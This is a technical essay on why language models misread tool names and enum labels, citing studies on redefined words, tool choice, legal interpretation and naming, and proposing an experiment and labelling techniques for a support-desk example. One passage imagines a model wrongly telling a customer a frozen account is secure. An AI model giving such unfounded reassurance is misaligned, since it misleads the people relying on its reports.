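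Label errors can follow the extension of a word's meaning when the definition is missing, since Wu and Xiao found the highest error rates on redefined common words. Goworek and Dubossarsky found, with one model from 2024, that a later sentence can also weaken or reverse a redefinition.

How firmly a definition is worded also affects how often models follow it. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested models on translation with prompts that supplied a meaning for a word. The models often used the supplied meaning even when the prompt told them to ignore it. When the prompt said that the word "means" something, they adopted that meaning 75.07 percent of the time. With "may mean", the rate was 57.34 percent, and every model showed a drop, ranging from 9 to 33 percentage points. The tentative wording seems to have made the models depend more on whether the rest of the sentence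 supported the supplied meaning. A model may likewise be more likely to use the ordinary sense of "critical" when a tool description reads "usually for outages" than when it reads "only for outages".

The reassignment audit, in which small open models kept using labels in their old sense, is weaker support than it first appears. Mishra and colleagues warn that their audit can identify which mapping an answer matches but not what produced the answer. A model that labels a strike "protest" may be relying on the word's ordinary meaning, or its training data may have included the same dataset with its original labels.

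The first premise is well supported when a label's definition is missing, tentative or contradicted. When one of the best models of late 2026 has a short, firm definition next to the request, the word's ordinary sense probably persists but seldom determines the answer. In that case the argument predicts few errors, though it could still predict their form.

### What nearness competes with

Some support for the second premise comes from models' internal states. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) took a few example requests for each tool and averaged the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, which gave one vector per tool. The vector closest to the model's state for a new request predicted which tool the request needed. Across eight models, shifting the state from one tool's vector towards another's switched the full tool name in the call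 for 56 to 78 percent of the pairs tested.

This resembles prototype chaining, but the averages come from requests, so even a tool with an arbitrary name like func_17 could have an average. The result suggests that models choose tools by some kind of closeness, but it doesn't establish that the senses of the label determine what is close.

Factors other than closeness in meaning also affect which tool a model calls. Liu and colleagues found that models call unsuitable tools far more often when the details of a request fit the tools' parameters. The order in which tools are listed matters too. To compare several influences at once, Li and colleagues varied the server name, tool name, description, recipient field name and order of two email tools. They tested all 32 combinations, with 50 requests for each.

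The field name had the largest effect for four of the five models. Li and colleagues' coefficients can be converted into how often a model would choose a tool that differed from its rival in only one respect. The four models with precise estimates would choose the tool with the better field name 94 to 99 percent of the time, the tool listed first 67 to 92 percent of the time, and the tool with the better tool name at most 84 percent of the time.

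The form of a request can reverse a model's preference between tools. When Li and colleagues' requests named an organisation and its code repository separately, all five models preferred tools with a separate field for each. Giving both as a single path in the same request, such as cedar-labs/web-dashboard, weakened this preference in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tools with one combined field.

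These results are limited evidence against the second premise, because the competing tools did the same job. None was clearly nearer to the request in meaning, so some other factor must have determined the choice. In an enum, parameter fit can't explain the choice, because low, normal, high and critical all go into the same field and the customer's details fit each of them equally well. List order could still explain it, but an experimenter can vary the order. The second premise is therefore more plausible for permitted values than for tools, though even for permitted values it should claim only that nearness in meaning makes a label more likely, other things being equal.

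### Human patterns and trained habits

We know least about the third premise. Chaining models such as Yu and Xu's predict human usage much better than chance, but they don't show how a language model picks labels. Yu suspected that ordinary training misses the regular patterns by which whole groups of words extend their meanings, so the study of meta-senses added special training.

People and models can also generalise differently. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people readily generalised the use of a made-up verb, "blorked", even when they associated no meaning with it. No language model did so in the same all-or-nothing way in the two experiments where comparing "blorked" with the meaning of a known verb was impossible or very difficult. The study concerns sentence patterns, so it doesn't show whether models extend word senses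 as people do. A defender of the argument could even cite it as a sign that models depend heavily on similarity of meaning.

Research on law raises a related doubt. American courts often interpret a legal text by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand it, and some scholars have proposed using language models to find out. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompting from the bench* that training on vast amounts of text is not enough to prepare models for this task. If a model is an unreliable judge of ordinary meaning, its label errors may not follow ordinary meaning closely.

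A more direct objection is that models also learn from the tools they use in training. Ronacher's report of July 2026 on the made-up fields in Pi's file edits gives a detailed example. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with two fields, oldText and newText. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 invented further fields, with names such as matchCase, notes, cost and newText2.

None of the older Claude models made this error. The newer ones made it in longer sessions, in which they had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines, but not when given a fresh request to edit a file. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved the error rate.

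Ronacher suspects the cause is training in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has fields for the file, the old text and the new text, plus an optional field called replace_all. The program accepts alternative names for some fields and silently discards unknown ones. In training, a call with a stray field could therefore have completed the task and earned the reward, so training would have done little to discourage such fields.

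The newer models may also have learned that an edit can have one extra option. Pi's replacements have no such option, so a model might invent a plausible name each time, which would explain why the names vary so much. The stray fields appear right after a long replacement text, when the model must either close the entry or continue it.

This explanation is a hypothesis. Ronacher examined Claude Code's program in its published form, which is hard to read, and couldn't see how Anthropic trained the models. But the explanation fits the older models' better performance, and the OpenAI coding models he tested didn't make the error.

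Habits similar to those behind the invented fields could also produce errors that look like stretched labels, such as the misuse of fetch_data in the example from *Hammer*, though the invented fields themselves are not stretched labels.

The ordinary meaning of "edit" didn't change between the older Claude models and Opus 4.8. If a label error appears in one version of a model but not the next, or only with tools that resemble those in training, a trained habit is the more likely cause. An error that occurs with the same word across many unrelated tools and models is better evidence that the word's ordinary meaning is the cause.

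### Stretching as reasonable reading

A rival view is that models do go beyond the text of a specification, but that this is not always a mistake, because every text leaves something out and a competent reader fills the gaps.

Grice (1975), a philosopher of language, proposed in *Logic and Conversation* that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating towards a shared purpose. They expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. Grice saw the same expectations in practical work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, and someone mixing a cake doesn't expect to be handed an oven cloth, though it may be useful later.

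A model can read a tool description the same way. If the whole description of archive_ticket were "Archives a ticket", a cooperative reader would assume that the tool doesn't permanently delete attachments, because the description would include something that important.

Wu and Xiao explain missing definitions in a similar way. Writers rely on knowledge they expect their readers to share (common ground), and a model that sees only part of a document may lack it.

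General words leave another kind of gap. In 1957 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that such words have "a core of settled meaning" and "a penumbra of debatable cases". An outage in one of two regions falls in the penumbra of the definition "service down for all customers".

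Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even apparently clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. In one of his examples, local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the ban should apply. Fuller also imagined two men charged under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One had nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was arrested before he fell asleep. The law seems aimed at the second man, even though only the first slept. Frederick Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* describes the debate as partly about how much language and purpose should each count when someone applies a rule.

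Models appear to give weight to both the wording of a rule and its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports five experiments covering 13 models. In the first, 115 people and four older models, including GPT-4o, judged whether someone had broken a rule. One rule banned dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates the wording of this rule but not its purpose, while a man with a naughty monkey does the reverse. Wording and purpose both affected the judgments of the people and of all four models.

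The models could have memorised earlier versions of these stories, so Nunes and colleagues also wrote new ones after the models' training data ended. People unexpectedly gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, and all four models shifted in the same direction. In a later experiment, more reasoning made no detectable difference to most models, but it led GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 to give more weight to purpose. The models were judging other people's conduct, not acting themselves. If more reasoning has the same effect on tool calls, it could make some models more willing to depart from a definition's literal wording to serve its apparent purpose.

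On this view, the support desk model isn't at fault for archiving contracts if only the code shows that this deletes them, or for choosing either priority when one of two regions is down. If we follow Fuller's emphasis on purpose, it might also not be at fault for marking a ticket "critical" because an intruder is emptying an account, as long as the prompt makes clear that the value is meant to get an engineer's immediate attention. Hart's penumbra doesn't cover that case, because the service is plainly up.

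Neither version excuses the "critical" label on the furious customer's ticket, because a speaker can cancel what their words would otherwise suggest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver who is low on fuel hears that there is a station around the corner and infers that it is open. The driver can't infer this if the speaker adds that they don't know whether it is open. Specifications can cancel suggestions in the same way. "Service down for all customers" rules out the suggestion that any serious problem is critical, and "permanently deletes attachments" rules out the suggestion that archiving keeps a file safe. The word "only" in "blocks outgoing payments only" cancels the suggestion that freezing an account keeps intruders out. A model that still tells a customer their frozen account is secure also breaks Grice's rule against saying things without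 "adequate evidence".

The reasonable-reading account and the three-premise argument can both be right, because the first is about whether a choice is justified and the second is about what causes it. When a specification doesn't address a case, both lead to the label's ordinary meaning. If the specification explicitly excludes the case, a reasonable reader stops using the label for it, but the three premises imply that the ordinary meaning will still cause some errors.

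### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment appears to test the whole argument. The studies of redefined words, category labels and tool names don't arrange their cases along a chain of senses, and the studies of chaining don't give a model a label with a specification. A single experiment could do both.

A tool that files photographs in a newspaper's library could take a caption and a category from an enum. The enum includes `march`, which the specification defines as "soldiers walking in step", and `other`, for pictures that fit no category. The test cases follow the chain of meanings that Hall Maudslay and colleagues recorded for "march" in ChainNet, from walking in step to a procession and then to a steady advance. The month of March is a separate word, not an extension of this one.

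| Caption | Relation to the specified sense | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry in step outside the palace | The specified sense | march |
| A crowd on its way to the town hall | One step along the chain | other |
| A century of steady progress in medicine | Two steps along the chain | other |
| Soldiers asleep in their barracks | Same subject, but no sense of the word | other |
| Heavy rain in the third month of the year | Unrelated word | other |

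No caption contains the word "march", so the model can't simply copy it. All captions go into the same field, so parameter fit can't favour one value over another, and the experimenter rotates the order of the values. In half of the runs, the neutral name K7 replaces march and the definition stays the same. The effect of the word at each distance $d$ is then:

$$E(d)=P_{\text{march}}(d)-P_{\text{K7}}(d)$$

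$P_{\text{march}}(d)$ and $P_{\text{K7}}(d)$ are the shares of captions $d$ steps along the chain that the model files under march and K7, respectively. If it files 40 percent of the processions under march but only 10 percent under K7, the word accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. The comparison is reliable only if both shares are close to 100 percent for the infantry.

The competing accounts predict different results:

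| Account | Errors with march | Errors with K7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of word meaning | Many at one step, fewer at two | Few |
| The model follows the definition | Few at any distance | Few |
| List order | Depend on where the value stands in the list | The same as with march |
| Habits from trained tools | Few, because tools rarely have a value called march | Few |
| Reasonable reading | Some at one step, until the specification excludes these cases | Few |

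To test the last account, the experimenter adds the sentence "Use `other` for everything else" to the specification and repeats every run. Errors that then disappear probably came from interpreting an incomplete specification. To test for trained habits, the experimenter can add a value common in real tools, such as `critical`, and compare models with different tool training.

A second ordinary word would make the test stronger. "Drill" can also name soldiers walking in step, but its other senses concern boring holes and practising for emergencies. If the experimenter changes the label from "march" to "drill" but keeps the definition, the errors should shift from processions to fire drills and holes in walls. None of the rival accounts predicts this shift when the extra sentence is in place.

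Errors may not decline with distance as predicted, because the dictionary already lists every sense in the chain. If a model compares a caption with each familiar use separately, as in exemplar chaining, medical progress may match "march" as well as a procession does. The rainy month could then lead to errors too. Captions just beyond any listed sense, such as a line of ants crossing a kitchen floor, would help show whether the model extends the word or only reuses a sense it has learned.

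A decline in errors between one step and two could also occur because the second step in ChainNet is normally a metaphor, and models might make fewer errors with metaphors. Comparing two senses of "neck" could help test this, because the neck of a bottle (a metaphor) and the neck of a shirt (a metonymy) are both one step from the body part.

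## Which labels are likely to be stretched

Until someone runs an experiment like the one with `march`, developers can only estimate which of their labels a model will stretch. Research on word meaning and on language models suggests seven warning signs. Five concern the word itself, one concerns the other options available, and one concerns the position of the definition.

The grades below are based on evidence from language models, not people. A sign counts as tested if an experiment varied it and measured a closely related error, such as a model returning to a word's usual meaning after the word was redefined. It has indirect support if the evidence comes from a different task or has another plausible explanation. No experiment measured stretching itself, so the size of each effect on real tool labels is unknown.

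| Warning sign | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A common word with a narrow technical meaning | critical, for a total outage only | Tested, mostly with replaced meanings rather than narrowed ones |
| A word with many senses | charge, run | Untested; indirect support if a sense other than the specified one is dominant |
| A frequent, easily retrieved word | open, send | Tested; small effect |
| An evaluative word | critical, safe, suspicious | Indirect support |
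| A word already used as a metaphor in computing | freeze, kill, archive | Indirect support |
| A gap that leaves only a near neighbour | a transfer tool but no refund tool | Tested, but word meaning is only one possible cause |
| A definition far from the point of use | a note early in a long prompt | Tested over short distances |

### Narrow meanings and strong associations

When the definition is missing, the first sign has the best evidence, since Wu and Xiao found the most errors on redefined common words. In their contract examples, as with "critical", the usual meaning is broader than the defined one. One contract defines "Term" as the period between two specified dates. When GPT-5.6-terra was given only the clause, it answered incorrectly about how long the required insurance had to stay in force. It answered correctly when it was also given the definition.

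A familiar meaning can also weaken a definition that is in the prompt, as Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, showed with 11 open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to name a word related to "doctor". The definition favours "forest" and the usual meaning favours "hospital". In the control version, the glossary gives the same definition to a neutral word such as "class". The difference between the two versions measures the interference from the usual meaning:

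$$\Delta=\bar S_{\text{neutral}}-S_{\text{doctor}},\qquad S=\log P(\text{forest})-\log P(\text{hospital})$$

$S$ measures how strongly the model prefers the defined answer to the familiar one, and $\bar S_{\text{neutral}}$ is its average over several neutral words. For a small Gemma model, the defined answer, "forest", was about 17 million times as likely as the familiar one, "hospital", when the word being defined was neutral, but only about 3,000 times as likely when it was "doctor". The usual meaning of "doctor" greatly weakened the preference for the defined answer but did not reverse it. A customer's message that also fits the usual meaning could make a reversal more likely.

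The average interference was positive for all 11 models. It was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, so it may be even smaller in the best current systems.

Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the familiar answer when the prompt contained no redefinition. A stronger preference predicted more interference. A ten-unit increase in preference on the logarithmic scale went with about 1.1 units more interference, which cuts the odds of the defined answer to roughly a third. This relation did not hold when the definition gave a word its opposite meaning, as in "small means big".

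The strength of a word's usual associations could explain several of the other warning signs, since frequent words, evaluative words and words with one dominant sense may all have strong associations. Mishra and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their protest reports, the collection in which models kept the original labels most often. It had only eight labels, with informative names such as "rally" and "march".

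### Frequent words

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* is the most direct test of the effect of word frequency. Its prompts gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings, and nine models translated sentences containing those nouns. Models used the new meaning 70.92 percent of the time for the most common nouns, 75.33 percent for moderately common nouns and 78.97 percent for the least common. The difference was similar when both the old and new meanings fitted the sentence.

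Models are therefore somewhat more likely to keep the usual meanings of frequent words, but this probably matters little for the best models. Even without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in about 98 percent of the prompts that did not tell it to ignore the definition, so word frequency could have made little difference.

The chaining studies suggest that people also extend frequent words because those words come to mind easily. The translation study does not support this for models, since the frequency of the English word that the model had to produce, estimated from its Mandarin equivalent, made no reliable difference. A model choosing from an enum has even less need to retrieve a word, because the permitted values are already in its prompt.

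Term frequency also predicted errors poorly in Wu and Xiao's tests. They ranked questions by how common or how rare the terms were and checked whether either ranking separated wrong answers from correct ones. The better of the two scored between 0.51 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

### Words with many senses

No published study appears to test whether labels with more senses cause more errors. The translation study avoided words with several strongly distinct senses. Goworek and Dubossarsky chose 30 words that varied in concreteness and number of senses, but they report no effect of either. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) relates how well models define Japanese words to the words' frequency and number of senses, but writing a definition is a different task from following one.

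Whether context settles a label's meaning may matter more than how many senses the label has. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) treats a word with several senses as a problem only if the context doesn't settle which one applies and the choice would change the answer. By this standard, a question about opening an account at a bank is clear, but a question about the weather "in Java" is not, because Java is both an island and a programming language. "Charge" also has many senses, but in a tool called charge_card, "card" leaves little doubt about which one is meant.

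A label could be more likely to be stretched if its specified sense isn't the dominant one. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on "may" and "must", which each have more than one sense ("may" can express permission or possibility). Larger models trained on general text handled the dominant sense of each word better and also preferred it. Similarly, if a support desk specifies its ticket category `minor` as "the customer is under 18", a model might still file trivial complaints there, because "minor" on a ticket usually means "not serious".

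### Evaluative words

"Critical", "safe" and "suspicious" express judgments, and ordinary English sets no exact threshold for them. A specification often replaces the judgment with a factual test. For example, it might reserve `suspicious` for accounts with three failed logins in an hour. If a customer writes that a payment looks suspicious, the model may choose `suspicious` because the word fits in ordinary English, even though every login succeeded.

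The indirect support comes from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who found that models cooperated more when the actions were labeled Cooperate and Defect than when they were labeled Circle and Square. But the shape names carry no praise or blame and also have nothing to do with the game, so either difference could explain the result. A better test would compare `critical` with an equally common descriptive word, such as `outage`, under the same definition.

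### Metaphors from computing

Words such as "freeze", "kill" and "archive" have an everyday meaning and an established meaning in computing, and a tool's specification can depart from both. Suppose a tool called kill_job only pauses a job. A model that relies on either familiar meaning will tell the user that the job has ended for good.

Wang's test included 30 technical definitions, such as "thread means process" and "port means socket". Familiar words like these typically lowered the odds of the defined answer about 13-fold compared with neutral words. The technical meanings had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, yet the everyday associations still interfered. The test didn't compare metaphors with other technical terms, so the interference may not come from the metaphor.

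Models may not reliably understand the standard technical meanings either. Ejaz (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* that most models were good at detecting false definitions of terms from an international standard but also rejected many correct ones. This too is only indirect evidence, because judging a definition is a different task from choosing a tool.

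### Gaps and distant definitions

When no suitable tool is available, models can call a similar one, but Liu and colleagues found that much of this effect comes from how well the request fits the tool's parameters. A missing tool therefore predicts wrong calls better than it predicts stretched labels. Stretching is likely only if the ordinary meaning of the similar tool's name covers the request, as "transfer" covers a refund.

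The evidence on distance comes from the translation study, where the position of the definitions mattered more than how often they were repeated. With two copies before the sentence to be translated, models used the new meaning 75.48 percent of the time. Moving one copy to after the sentence raised this to 84.22 percent. Adding more copies before the sentence did not help, and with five the rate was 71.65 percent.

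Models don't always understand a definition better when it is near the end of the prompt. When they were told to ignore the new meaning, placing one copy of the definition at the start and one at the end still raised use of that meaning from 61.94 to 77.83 percent. The prompts were also short, so the study didn't test cases where thousands of words separate a tool's definition from the customer's message, as may happen in a working system.

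### A worked example

Suppose a customer asks the support desk to pause their paid subscription. The desk has no tool for this, but it has freeze_account and close_account. People talk about freezing a gym membership, so in ordinary English "freeze" covers the request, but freeze_account would block the customer's outgoing payments and leave the subscription running.

The scores in this example are invented. Each one stands for how well an option suits the request in the model's judgment: 2.0 for freeze_account, 1.0 for close_account and 1.5 for making no call. To turn the scores into probabilities, we exponentiate each one and divide by the total:

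$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 4.48, which add up to 14.59. Dividing 7.39 by 14.59 gives freeze_account a probability of 0.51. The last column shows what happens when the developers add a tool called pause_subscription with a score of 3.5.

| Option | Score | Probability without pause_subscription | Probability with pause_subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
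| freeze_account | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| close_account | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| No call | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| pause_subscription | 3.5 | – | 0.69 |

(The columns don't add up to exactly one because of rounding.)

A plain chaining model has no option for making no call. In Yu and Xu's models, the speaker must choose an existing word, so the probabilities of the words add up to one. For the two original tools, such a model would give freeze_account a probability of 0.73 and close_account 0.27, which makes a wrong call certain. A language model can also reply that it can't pause subscriptions, so the calculation needs an option for that. The plain model is a better fit for a required enum field, where the language model must choose one of the listed values.

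The example leaves out each tool's position in the list, which Li and colleagues included in their version of the formula. If being listed first added 1.0 to freeze_account's score, its probability before the new tool was added would be 0.74 instead of 0.51. Their results can't be used to estimate a realistic score for making no call, because every tool in their main comparisons could do the job and they excluded the few trials in which the model called no tool.

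The example also leaves out whether the tool's parameters fit the request. The freeze_account tool has no field for an end date, so the model could be less likely to call it if the customer wants the pause to last until March. The model in the example also can't ask the customer a question first.

Another simplification is the assumption that the new tool reduces every other probability by the same proportion. Adding pause_subscription would probably lower the probability of freeze_account more than that of close_account, because freeze_account had served as its substitute.

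### Ranking the support desk's labels

The following ranking is a prediction of how often a model would stretch each label. Nobody knows how much weight each warning sign deserves, so the order is based on judgment.

| Rank | Label | Main warning signs | Expected wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | critical | Narrow meaning, evaluative word, no better value in the list | set_priority with "critical" for a furious customer with a wrong invoice |
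| 2 | freeze_account | Narrow meaning, computing metaphor, no tool for locking out an intruder | freeze_account to keep a stranger from logging in |
| 3 | archive_ticket | Computing metaphor, no tool for safe storage | archive_ticket to preserve signed contracts for an audit |

"Critical" ranks first because the model must choose a value for every ticket and many messages fit the word's ordinary meaning. In the translation study, models used a supplied meaning 85.86 percent of the time when the sentence fitted it, but only 64.29 percent when the sentence fitted the familiar meaning. Similarly, an angry message about money fits "critical" in its ordinary sense of "serious".

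The tool freeze_account ranks second because the ordinary meaning of its name covers requests as different as stopping an intruder and pausing a subscription. But the model can decline to call it, and the word "only" in its specification sets a firm limit.

The specification of archive_ticket is the clearest warning because "permanently deletes attachments" directly contradicts a request to keep them, whereas "service down for all customers" only narrows the meaning of "critical". This ranking fits Wang's finding that interference was lowest when a definition reversed a word's meaning. However, those items required a synonym and the others required a related word, so the wording of the question could explain the lower interference.

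The archive_ticket label would rank first by damage, because nobody can recover the deleted contracts. An unnecessary "critical" label wastes an engineer's time, but a colleague can correct it.

The same reasoning predicts that models will under-use a tool when its specification is broader than its label suggests. Suppose the desk adds a tool called send_receipt, specified as "sends the customer any document on file, including contracts and tax statements". A customer asks for last year's tax statement, and the model replies that it can't send one because a tax statement isn't a receipt. The email experiment by Li and colleagues indirectly supports this prediction, since models avoided a usable tool because its recipient_id field sounded as if it wouldn't accept an email address.

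## Writing labels that keep their specified meaning

A developer naming a tool or a value can choose a familiar word whose usual meaning fits the specification, redefine a familiar word, or use a neutral code. The support desk's developers redefined "critical", which is the riskiest choice if the definition may not reach the model. In Wu and Xiao's tests without definitions, redefined familiar words caused the most errors, and familiar words used in their usual meaning caused the fewest.

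The best models of late 2026 rarely misread a short redefinition next to the question, so a good definition can make up for a poor label. But developers often change models, and prompts grow, so the safest default is a familiar word that already fits the intended meaning. When no such word exists, a neutral code works well for some jobs but badly for others.

### A code word for a fixed setting

Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) describes an agent that called a search tool with a query and a number, `top`, that set how many results came back. The engineers wanted to compare different settings, so the prompt told the model to use 9 every time. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 68.4 percent of 1,135 calls.

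The engineers then replaced the number with a field named `code` and told the model to fill in "dinosaur", without telling it what the word meant. Software behind the tool looked up "dinosaur" and set the number of results to 9, along with two other search settings. The model supplied the right code in all 1,135 calls, and the engineers saw no failures in dozens of later experiments.

Microsoft attributes the difference to meaning. A model has learned what `top` does, so it may adjust the number to improve the search, but it has no reason to adjust "dinosaur". This is plausible, but the change of format could also explain the result. A model can write 15 instead of 9 to get more results, but the prompt gave it no second code word to write. The engineers never tried a code such as "top-k=9", which would have kept the new format and restored the meaning. They saw similar problems in other models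 up to GPT-5-mini, but the 68.4 percent figure is for GPT-4o-mini alone.

The task also became easier in a way that wouldn't help the support desk. The model only had to copy "dinosaur", while the support desk's model has to decide which tickets meet the definition of priority K7. The perfect score is evidence for using codes when the model has nothing to decide.

### Names that a model expects

When a model has to choose a tool, a neutral name removes a useful clue. In the tests with random and numbered names, small models often chose the wrong tool when only their descriptions distinguished the tools. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports a similar problem with tool results. Claude made fewer things up in retrieval tasks when its tools returned meaningful names, or even numbers counting up from zero, instead of long random identifiers.

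Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, go further and rename tools to match what a model expects. Their method, PA-Tool, gives the model a tool's description without its name and asks for a name 32 times, with some randomness. It then scores each suggestion $s_i$ by counting how many of the others resemble it:

$$\phi(s_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[d(s_i,s_j)\le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\big]$$

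Here $d$ is the number of single-character changes that turn one name into another, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion. Suppose a model is given the description "blocks outgoing payments only" and suggests block_payments, block_payment, blocks_payments and freeze_account. The longest has 15 characters, so two names count as similar if they differ by at most three changes. Each of the three "block" names scores 2, and freeze_account scores 0. PA-Tool breaks the tie by choosing the name closest to the model's most likely suggestion.

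Lee and colleagues assume that a model converges on the kinds of names it saw often in training. To check this, they trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool names and descriptions, and the models' suggestions did become more alike. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the original and new names. The first two result columns come from one benchmark and the last from another.

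| Model | No tool fits | Several tools needed | Choosing one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 → 86.2 | 75.1 → 72.6 | 12.4 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 → 88.2 | 78.3 → 84.9 | 49.5 → 55.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 43.6 → 60.6 | 79.1 → 80.5 | 56.2 → 62.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.5 → 66.0 | 78.7 → 88.3 | 58.1 → 68.6 |

PA-Tool's largest gain, 17 points for Llama3.2-3B, was on requests that no tool fits, which is the case closest to stretching. But many of the errors that PA-Tool removed were invented tool names. For Llama3.1-8B, these fell by 80 percent, while mix-ups between tools with similar functions fell by 24 percent. Constrained decoding also prevents invented names, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on choosing one tool from 49.5 to 78.1 percent without any renaming. A developer who already uses strict mode should therefore expect a smaller benefit from PA-Tool. Larger models also gained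 less on average, although GPT-4.1-mini improved by 12.1 points on tasks that needed several tools.

The scoring formula may not matter much. Using the names the model suggested most often raised Llama3.2-3B's score on requests that no tool fits to 65.7 percent, a higher score than with PA-Tool. Names that two people with software training wrote by hand raised the score to 55.2 percent.

New names can also be less precise than old ones. Three people with software experience compared the old and new names of 199 tools. They preferred the new name about half the time and the old one about a tenth of the time. They liked the change from Figlet to ascii_converter, but not the change from ProductComparison to compare_options, which leaves out the word "product". A vaguer name could make stretching more likely, because its ordinary meaning covers more requests.

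PA-Tool and Microsoft's code word take opposite approaches to naming because they suit different jobs. A name that matches the description helps a model choose a tool, but a model that has to pass on a fixed setting does better with a label it doesn't need to interpret.

PA-Tool's first step could also serve as a quick check on an existing label. The support desk could give a model the description "moves the ticket to storage and permanently deletes attachments" and ask it to suggest names for the tool. If most of the suggestions mention deletion, archive_ticket leaves out something important. No one appears to have tested whether this check predicts whether models will stretch a label.

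### Older lessons about names

Before language models, people had to remember or guess the names of computer commands. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computing. The probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20 in every area. In *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, Brennan (1996) noted that people who want to remove a file might try "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash".

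Brennan also reports the group's finding that, in an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term had only a 15 percent chance of meaning the same command. A developer who finds "archive" obvious therefore shouldn't assume that colleagues or customers would expect it to do the same thing.

Furnas and his colleagues recommended giving each command many alternative names. In a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau quotes, they report that these names can improve success rates three to five times. Alternative names are less useful for a model, which receives the list of tools and doesn't have to guess their names. Several names for one tool would only lengthen the list. The developer can put customers' words in the description instead: "Customers who ask to 'lock' an account usually want to stop logins, which this tool does not do."

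In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving their programs names that suggested more than the programs did. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so misleads many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. *Truly Part of You* describes the same test on a program that represented happiness as a "STATE-OF-MIND". The program looks much less impressive when that label is replaced with "G1073".

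These names misled only the people who read them, since an ordinary program runs the same way whatever its parts are called. A language model reads the names too, so a misleading name can also change the model's behavior. Developers can apply McDermott's test before they run any model. If freeze_account were named G0034 and described as "blocks outgoing payments only", nobody would think it keeps an intruder out.

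### Rewriting the support desk's labels

The table applies six techniques to the support desk. Some require a new tool or a code change as well as new wording.

| Technique | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the effect | freeze_account | block_outgoing_payments |
| State what is excluded | "Blocks outgoing payments only" | "Blocks outgoing payments. Does not stop logins, incoming payments or changes of address." |
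| Contrast neighbours | "Moves the ticket to storage and permanently deletes attachments" | "Moves the ticket to storage and permanently deletes attachments. To keep attachments, use store_ticket_with_files." |
| Offer "none of these" | low, normal, high, critical | low, normal, high, critical, none_of_these |
| Repeat the definition | A note in the tool's declaration | The same note, plus a line after the customer's message: "critical = service down for all customers" |
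| Move the rule into code | The model chooses "critical" | The model reports how many customers have lost service, and the code sets the priority |

A tool can be named for its effect, which is what the program does, or for its purpose, which is what someone hopes to achieve with it. For example, secure_account names the purpose of a tool that blocks outgoing payments, but the tool achieves that purpose only if blocking payments is enough. The name block_outgoing_payments doesn't imply that the tool also protects logins. Similarly, archive_ticket could become store_ticket_and_delete_attachments, which is clumsy but includes the irreversible step in the name the model reads.

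The evidence for this technique is indirect. *Lexical Semantics in Human-Computer Communication*, a 1984 survey by Rosenberg, reports that people guess what a command does from how closely the ordinary meaning of its name resembles the possible actions. No published experiment appears to compare naming a tool for its effect with naming the same tool for its purpose.

Anthropic recommends naming a parameter `user_id` instead of `user`, since "user" could mean a name, an email address or an account number. The more specific name works only if the field takes an identifier, as Li and colleagues' test of `recipient_id` showed.

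#### Exclusions

Few tool descriptions adequately state what the tool doesn't do. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools from one to five on six qualities. They counted an average score below three on any quality as a defect. By this measure, 97.1 percent of the descriptions had at least one defect, and 89.8 percent failed to state the tool's limits adequately. Companies' official tools did no better than volunteers'. For example, PayPal's entire description of create_invoice was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

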